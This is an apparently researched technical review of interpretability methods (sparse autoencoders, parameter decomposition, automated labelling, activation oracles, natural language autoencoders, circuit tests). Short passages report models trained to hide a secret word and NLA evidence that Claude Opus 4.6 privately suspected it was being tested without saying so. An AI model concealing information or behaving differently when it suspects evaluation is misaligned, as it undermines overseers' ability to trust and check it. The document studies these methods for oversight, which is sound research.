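The score also gives equal weight to every tenth of a point of loss, although the last few tenths take most of a model's training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a small language model with a normal loss of 2.71. They compared versions of the model that use only some of its parts with the full model at earlier points in its training. A version with a loss of 2.84 predicted only as well as the full model had after 27% of its training, and a version with a loss of 3.02 only as well as it had after 8%. If removing the relevant layers gave a loss of 10.0, these versions would score 98% and 96% on loss recovered.

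Large models show the same problem. When OpenAI researchers used an SAE with 16 million features to replace activations at a single layer of GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. The SAE's features therefore describe a much weaker model, and the abilities that GPT-4 gained in the other 90% of its training may be the ones people most want to understand.

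Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activations can predict much of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the autoencoder must be systematically leaving out structured information, not just noise. Some researchers add the error back as an "error node" when they study a circuit. This restores the model's behaviour, but nobody can say what the node contains.

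What an SAE leaves out also depends on its training text. Kissane and colleagues looked for features that represent refusing a harmful request. They found that SAEs trained on general web-style text usually lacked good ones, while SAEs trained on text in a chat format had them. So a researcher who finds no feature for a concept cannot conclude that the model lacks the concept.

### Splitting and absorption

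A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but it also changes the features. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one might have separate features for poodles, guide dogs and dogs in cartoons. Researchers call this feature splitting. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every passage in the training data would be very sparse and accurate but useless as an explanation.

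Bushnaq and colleagues measured feature splitting in transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features. Almost all the features were in use at both sizes, but the team compared their directions and found that the larger transcoders had mostly divided up old features instead of discovering new ones. Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem. A separate feature for poodles isn't wrong, but researchers can't count a model's features this way, because the total depends on the transcoder size they chose.

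Absorption harms the labels more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe an example based on work by Chanin and colleagues. An SAE might have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general feature should also be active on "lion", but the specific one can prevent this.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to fold a general property into a more specific feature. Suppose that "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the token "lion" contains both at strength 1. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, the penalty is 2α. If the "lion" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, the SAE can rebuild the same vector with that feature alone. The sum has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41α. Training therefore tends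 to produce a "starts with L" feature that is active on "lemon" and "lamp" but not on "lion".

A researcher who checks a feature's label on a handful of words could easily miss the cases where the feature fails to activate. This would matter more if someone monitored a model using a general feature for false statements, because a narrower feature might have absorbed the cases they wanted to catch. Absorption gets worse as researchers allow fewer features to be active at once, so they can reduce it by allowing more, which makes explanations longer.

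Leask and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that SAEs do not find a definitive set of basic units at any dictionary size. Features change with the size of the dictionary, and researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. A "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on the features of another SAE, can also break those features down into more specific ones. A model may still have basic units, but researchers cannot assume that an SAE has found them just because its features are sparse and have sensible labels.

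### Do two runs find the same features?

An SAE starts training with random weights, which are set by a number called a seed. If the SAE recovers the model's own features, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the features of one SAE with those of the other so that the two sets matched as closely as possible.

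A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (This allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, though two random directions in such a large space would be almost perpendicular.) Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

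Many unshared features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. So a feature can have a sensible label and still not appear in another run. Features from SAEs trained on random, untrained networks can also have plausible labels.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the team compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

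They also compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 features and about 60 of them active per token:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

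Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. TopK leaves much less variance unexplained than the older ReLU design, but its features depend far more on the random seed. JumpReLU keeps most of TopK's gain in accuracy and has about a third as many unstable features. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, is more stable than JumpReLU but slightly less accurate. All four newer types have a smaller reconstruction error than the ReLU design, but more unstable features.

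Longer training improves stability only up to a point. With TopK, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Pooling features from several runs is more promising. The team built a new dictionary from the pooled features most likely to reappear, then trained it briefly. The result was more stable than an ordinary SAE and about as accurate, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

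The unstable features also seem to matter less. Removing them changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even though the team removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Many unstable features respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. But as with the weak neuron activations in the previous section, a small average effect could hide a large one in a few cases.

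### Features that are not single directions

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features differ between runs but lie in much the same region of activation space. Suppose that a network stores something in a plane. One dictionary could represent any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of three directions 120 degrees apart. Another could do the same with those three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction in one dictionary is then at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, so their cosine similarity is at most 0.5. Under the 0.7 rule, the two dictionaries share no features, even though they describe the same plane.

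To check whether this could explain the instability, the team made artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first group almost perfectly every time. In the second group, a learned feature had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The experiment shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

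Engels and colleagues have found features in language models that are not single directions. The dial in the digit-adding network from the first section shows what an SAE can miss in such cases. If the network places the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart, it adds 3 by turning 108 degrees from any starting digit. An SAE can give each digit its own correctly labeled feature, but the ten labels don't show that 9 is next to 0 or that the network adds by turning.

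A researcher can recover some of this by measuring the angles between the learned directions. Neighbouring digits would have a cosine similarity of about 0.81, and plotting all ten would reveal the circle. This is easy if the researcher already suspects a circle and knows which ten features to plot. But a dictionary of 131,000 features has more than 8 billion pairs to compare, and the shape may be less familiar than a circle.

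### Do features survive a paraphrase?

If two sentences mean the same thing and a model treats them alike, an SAE should find similar features in both. Ladner and Althoff tested this in five model families. They paraphrased Wikipedia sentences by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before a chosen target word, or having a language model rewrite the sentence. For each sentence, they recorded the paraphrases' activations at the target word and found the smallest box containing them, defined by a range for each coordinate. Then they searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence.

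The table gives the overlap that remained at the worst point they found, averaged over each model's layers. Overlap is the number of features on both top-20 lists divided by the number on at least one list.

| Model | SAE, one synonym | SAE, rewritten | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
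| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.13 means that about 5 do. These are not results for a typical paraphrase. The worst point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, because it can combine coordinates from different paraphrases. The target words were also the ones with the most dictionary senses, and an automatically chosen synonym can change a sentence's meaning.

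A search like this shows the overlap can fall at least this far, but it may have missed worse points. To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff used a formal verifier, which passes the whole box through the network at once. For example, if an activation x lies between 0.4 and 0.9, then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.8, and a ReLU turns that range into 0 to 0.8. The result is an upper limit on the error in any coordinate, for every point in the box. The true error can't exceed this limit but may be much smaller.

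For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the certified limit was typically below 1, which is about as much as the paraphrases changed the residual stream itself. The limit was much higher in later layers, but the search also found larger errors in those layers, so loose limits don't fully explain the rise.

The pair then retrained the SAE at layer 6 with an extra penalty on the range of possible errors. This verification-aware training lowered the certified limit by about 90%. It also shortened the explanations, because the number of active features fell from about 74 to 14, but the SAE copied the original sentences slightly less accurately. The gain depends on the size of the box. With a very small box of the same size for every sentence, the typical limit rose instead, from 11 to 30.

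Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. But GPT-2's next-token prediction changed on 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym. A faithful SAE should show different features when the model's computation changes, so some of the lost overlap may reflect real changes in GPT-2's computation. Counting only paraphrases that leave the model's predictions almost unchanged could help separate these changes from SAE errors.

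### Dividing the weights instead

SAEs and transcoders both learn from activations, which are the results of a model's computations. The weights carry out those computations, and parameter decomposition divides them directly. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, VPD, writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a subcomponent. When the matrix acts on a vector x, the subcomponent computes the dot product v · x and adds u, multiplied by that number, to the output. Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting all the subcomponents.

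VPD also trains a helper network to estimate how much each subcomponent matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss has five terms. The first two measure how much the model's output changes when VPD partly or fully ablates subcomponents that supposedly don't matter. One uses random ablations, and the other searches for the most damaging combination. The third term penalizes every subcomponent that a token needs, and the fourth adds a penalty for subcomponents that many tokens need, which encourages VPD to split up those with several functions. The fifth keeps Δ small. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes an earlier version that used only random ablations, and tests it mainly on toy models.

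The search for damaging combinations matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Ablating both changes nothing, so a test that ablates all the "unimportant" subcomponents together could miss them. VPD also tests ablating only one, which changes the output by 5, so both must be counted as important.

The same rule discourages feature splitting. If VPD divided one mechanism into many narrow copies, switching several back on would make the output too large. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents. It used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, while transcoders used nearly all the features they were given.

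The team applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, decomposing every weight matrix except those that turn tokens into vectors and back. It found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needs 205 for an average token. The decomposition included the attention layers, which SAEs and transcoders handle poorly. In these layers, one pair of subcomponents makes tokens attend to the text just before them. The pair works across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of the mechanism.

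The result's faithfulness depends on how many subcomponents one keeps. With all of them and no Δ, the model performs as well as it did after 82% of its training. With only those whose importance is above 0.1 for each token, which are about as easy to interpret as features from ordinary transcoders, that figure drops to 11%. The 11% figure is similar to the result for GPT-4's SAE, although VPD replaced nearly the whole model and the SAE replaced one layer.

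VPD also fails a harder version of its own test. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much predictions differ) between the original and ablated outputs was 0.83. After 320 steps, it was 40. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition needs to withstand every possible attack, since even a good one might fail on extremely rare combinations, but they have no rule for how robust it must be.

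In May 2026 the team described its approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", in a post narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Later results are less encouraging for VPD itself. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. To test whether the parts were interpretable, a judge model was shown four passages that activate a part and one that does not, and asked to find the odd one out. Guessing would give 20%. VPD scored 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. Better settings might improve these scores, because the paper proposes a rival method and Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD to decompose all of a model's matrices together.

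The rival method scored 62% and 57%. It ties each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations and is trained to reproduce the matrix's own output, which is easier than working backwards from the model's final answer. Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is the largest model in this line of work, but Cao and colleagues decomposed only one of its matrices. The largest model they decomposed more fully is GPT-2 small, with 72 matrices and 124 million parameters. They also dropped VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and survive ablation in any combination. Their parts are easier to read, but there is less reason to think they are the model's own mechanisms.

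Another way to reach larger models is to decompose only the parts needed for a chosen set of inputs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) does this for a 12-layer model and two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents. Swapping the outputs of two pairs of them made the model give each completion to the other library, with almost no effect on other text. This is strong evidence that those subcomponents carry the two associations, but weaker evidence that no others do, because a model may have several mechanisms for one task and the method can reproduce the answer with just some of them.

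The results of parameter decomposition also vary with the random seed. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when VPD decomposed the four-layer model with different seeds, the best matches between subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required to count a feature as shared.

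## How accurate are the descriptions given to parts?

A decomposition produces unlabeled components, and there are too many for people to label by hand. Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for two of Google's models, contains tens of millions of features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Language models therefore write most of the labels, and other language models score them.

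### From activating text to a label

The usual method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to SAE features. The researchers took 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded a feature's activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10. They picked the 20 fragments with the highest activations and gave GPT-4 five of them, with the activations. GPT-4 wrote a possible description of when the feature is active, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the feature's activations on test fragments.

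In the first results, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored badly, that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that the method worked less well on larger models.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a model to write several descriptions of each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. These descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics, so how much the scores show about their quality depends on what those metrics measure.

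Labels also depend on which examples the labelling model is given. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may have little in common with those that activate it weakly, and according to *NeuronScope* (2026), forcing a single description on a neuron produces vague generalisations. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model receives documents from every level of activation, including some with no activation. A judge model then predicts each document's level from the description.

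### What the scores measure

In simulation scoring, a model reads the description and predicts the component's activation on every token. If a is the true activation on a token and p is the predicted one, the score is the correlation

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

where ā and p̄ are averages and the sums run over all tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

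The score depends heavily on the test text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens and the feature is fully active on ten of them, five after "don't" and five after "won't". If "stop" appears only once elsewhere, the broad description scores 0.95 and the narrow one 0.71. If "stop" appears ten times elsewhere, the broad description's score drops to 0.70. Test sets usually favour broad descriptions because they mix the passages where a feature is most active with random text, which rarely contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it.

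Detection is a simpler test, in which a judge reads the description and a passage and decides whether the component is active anywhere in the passage. It ignores where the component is active and how strongly. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees the passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description.

Researchers can also ask a language model to write new text from the description and test whether that text activates the component. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used five sentences that should activate a feature and five that should not. A description passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. Both descriptions of the "stop" feature could pass this test, because a model given the narrow one would write only sentences that activate the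 feature, and a model given the broad one would probably write a few. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA, an agent that uses the results of one experiment to design the next, so it could in principle find that "please stop" does not activate the feature.

A high score may also reflect how researchers built the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. Passages where the feature was inactive had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, reached 96.9% accuracy (averaged over active and inactive passages), compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. On 500 new features, a rule without that information reached 90.2%, compared with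 84.4% for the language models.

Simulation has a similar weakness. Neuronpedia cuts its stored passages so that the strongest activation is usually on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.73.

This means that a score of 84% is not, by itself, evidence for a description. It does not prove that the judges used such shortcuts, and removing the differences in marks did not change the score of the judge that Chen tested. The study also does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. A better check is whether the score falls when the descriptions are shuffled among features. On passages cut at random positions, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.33 when given the right descriptions and 0.01 when given shuffled ones. Those descriptions therefore contain information about the features, though a correlation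 of 0.33 leaves most of the variation in activations unexplained.

### When the feature is rare

Even a fair test can mislead if half of its passages contain the feature, because false alarms pile up when a feature is rare, as they did for the neuron that fires in 1 passage in 1,000. How much this matters depends on how rare the feature is. Suppose again that a judge using a description is right about 95% of the passages where the feature is active (its sensitivity) and 95% of those where it is not (its specificity). If the feature is active in a share p of all passages, the share of "present" verdicts that are right is

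0.95p / [0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)]

| Passages with the feature | "Present" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

For the feature in the last row, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.9% to be right half the time. Measuring a specificity that high takes thousands of passages without the feature, but *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* scored each feature on only 640 tokens. A random sample that small would probably contain no strong activations for most features, so the researchers added passages they knew would activate them.

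The 2% figure applies when someone reads a passage and uses the description to predict whether the feature will be active. When someone instead starts from an active feature and looks up its label, the label fits 95% of the time. A complete explanation has to make predictions, so it needs the much higher specificity.

### The same unit in another dataset

In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the text researchers use to study it. They looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often suggested a simple concept, but those from another dataset suggested a different one. Testing either label on held-out sentences from the same dataset might well have confirmed it. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron that also occasionally responds to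 text about tornadoes, and researchers who studied it using storm reports might label it differently.

A dataset can also lack any text that activates a feature, even when other text would. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its dataset activated them. They wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses in the model's output. These prompts activated 62% of the supposedly dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers.

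### What a component does to the output

A label based on inputs can miss what a component adds to the output, as Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron showed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example where understanding a feature requires looking at both inputs and outputs. The feature is active in text about competition in business, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

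The team used two methods to describe a feature's effects. One applies the model's decoder directly to the feature's direction and lists the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. The other sets the feature to a high value on random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns each list into a description.

The team tested both kinds of description on inputs and outputs. The input test was the one with ten generated sentences. For the output test, the team amplified the described feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think". They made two more sets of text by amplifying random features, and a judge had to pick the set that matched the description. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

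Descriptions based on activating text did better on inputs, and those based on effects did better on outputs, by as much as 15–30 percentage points. Transluce's neuron descriptions had the best input scores of any method for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but descriptions based on effects scored higher on outputs. This makes sense because Transluce chose each description for how well it predicted activations.

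For most types of feature, combining all three sources of evidence gave the best results on both tests, but the best output scores were only about 66% for features in the residual stream and 45–50% for MLP features. The output test is noisy, and amplifying one MLP feature may change the text too little for a judge to notice, so some accurate descriptions may fail it.

The team also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the description of effects was more general or covered a different aspect of the feature. So a label can pass an input test and still omit much of what matters to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues' test with simulated activations is stricter, because it measures the damage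 to the model's predictions.

### Models that put activations into words

Some researchers train a language model to describe a whole activation vector, without using a dictionary. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. They added the vector to the oracle's residual stream at a placeholder token, which was followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The training set had about a million examples, which included questions about the other model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions asking for the words just before or after the activation. The researchers knew each answer from the text.

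They then tried the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn to describe activations without needing questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², as in an SAE, but with English in place of the list of feature strengths. Both copies are first trained on Claude-written summaries of the source text. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode.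 The final NLAs account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can be false even when the activation can be reconstructed accurately from it. For example, a verbaliser could write "Belgium" for every activation about France and "France" for every activation about Belgium. If the reconstructor learned the same code, it would rebuild every vector perfectly from a false description. The training on summaries makes such a code less likely, but a high reconstruction score cannot rule it out.

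### Telling a true description from an invented one

Verbalisers can invent details. For a passage about Korean history, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that reappeared at several nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, which people can verify by reading it. Nobody knows whether the checks work as well for claims about what the model is computing.

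A description may also be correct without reflecting the model's computation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared a trained verbaliser with the same language model given only the original text. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, both were right 64% of the time with Llama. With Ministral, the model given only the text did better, by 68% to 61%. Accuracy on such questions can't show that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the prompt.

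The team then trained the verbaliser on facts about invented people that the target model had not been trained on. The verbaliser got 12–45% of these facts right, depending on the type of fact, though it should have got none right if its answers came only from the target's activations. When only the target had been trained on the facts, existing verbalisers scored zero. This may be due to how those verbalisers were trained, since Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles can recover biographical facts from a fine-tuned model.

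A stricter test keeps the words the same and changes the model's internal state. The post *current activation oracles are hard to use* used phrases like "That means we only need to", taken from a model's work on problems that either did or did not give enough information to solve them. The oracle gave the same verdict for both problems in 53 of 54 pairs. It did better when researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, and detected the change while the model's text still looked normal to another language model. So oracles can detect some internal changes, but a fluent answer doesn't show that they have detected the relevant one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced vague and invented answers.

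Interventions provide better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the NLA's description to mention a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit might only have promoted those words, so the team ran another experiment in which the prompt rewarded even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, although the edit named no number. But the result was fragile, and the team could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

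Evidence from outside the network can also help test descriptions. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language. The team could check this cause without the NLA.

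Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without saying so in its output, and this suspicion appeared less often when the team made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation tracking artificial wording or benchmark format would change in the same way. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by using real requests that look like benchmark questions and tests that look like ordinary requests. If the descriptions mentioned testing only for the real requests, they would be tracking the format.

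## Does a circuit that passes its tests explain the behaviour?

Even perfect descriptions of a network's components would leave out how the components work together. Researchers try to explain this by identifying circuits, which are sets of components and connections thought to carry out one particular behaviour. They usually test a circuit by ablating everything else in the network.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described what has become the most studied circuit in a language model. It shows how much a circuit can explain, and how it can do well on one test but badly on another.

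### The indirect-object circuit

The model is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The team wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects.

They scored the model by its logit difference, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

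To find the circuit, the team worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. To test whether a head affected the output directly, they recorded its activation on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi. They then inserted that activation while the model processed the original sentence, and held every other head at its original value so that the change could not reach the output through them. If the logit difference fell, the head directly supported the right answer. The team then looked for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had found, and repeated this step back towards the input.

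They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
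| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push against the names they attend to, which makes the model less confident |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Help to copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The team kept the MLP layers intact in these experiments. The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

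The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. The team therefore added a sentence about Mary, such as one saying she had a good day, between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This is good evidence because the passages differ from those the team used to find the circuit, though the team admits that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

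### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(X) is the average logit difference when only the heads in X work normally. The team ablates every other head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences with three unrelated names. X∖K means X without the heads in K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
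- **Circuit completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there should be a set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit should perform like the model, it should still do so when researchers remove the same heads from both, and every head in the circuit should affect its performance in at least one situation.

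On the first criterion, faithfulness, the gap between the circuit and the model was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. But a faithful circuit can still be incomplete.

### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either is enough to produce the right answer. The logit difference is 4 if at least one works and 0 if neither does.

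| Heads removed | Whole model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removes one head at a time will see no change in the score and may decide that neither head matters. A circuit containing only A or only B is perfectly faithful, because it scores 4, the same as the model. The completeness test shows that such a circuit is missing a head. When K = {A} is removed from both the model and the circuit containing only A, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 4.

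A test of minimality also has to account for B when checking whether A is needed. Removing A from the larger circuit changes nothing as long as B is there. With B already removed (K = {B}), removing A lowers the score from 4 to 0, which shows that A belongs in the circuit.

Something similar happened in GPT-2 small when Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. The team called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. One of the negative name movers even began to support the right answer. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. The team suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues also found backup behaviour in large language models, so the problem isn't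 confined to one small model or one task.

Backup heads also complicate completeness. In the example, A and B both contribute on every input, whereas a backup head may contribute little until another head fails. An account of how the model processes an ordinary sentence could therefore leave out the backup head and still be accurate. But anyone who wanted to remove the behaviour by deleting the name movers would need to know about the backup head, and the completeness criterion is designed for this purpose.

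Checking every subset of the 26 heads is impractical because there are about 67 million. Wang and colleagues therefore tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the model. They then searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time, choosing each to widen the gap. The circuit failed this hardest version of the test, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The sets that caused the largest gaps usually mixed heads from several groups, and the team couldn't explain them.

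A circuit can be faithful without being complete. A simpler circuit of 13 heads left out the backup and negative heads, among others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but removing random sets or whole groups of heads quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Leaving out heads that oppose the right answer can hide the omission of heads that support it.

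For minimality, the team found a set K for every head such that removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, which is a low threshold. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

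### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They have three common choices:

- **Zero ablation** sets an activation to zero. This removes everything the component contributes, including information that is the same for every prompt, and can put later layers in a state they never normally meet.
- **Mean ablation** uses the average over a set of prompts. It removes what varies between them, such as which name to output, but keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that the next word is a name.
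- **Resample ablation** uses the activation from another prompt. It also keeps what stays constant, but each activation is one that the model really produces.

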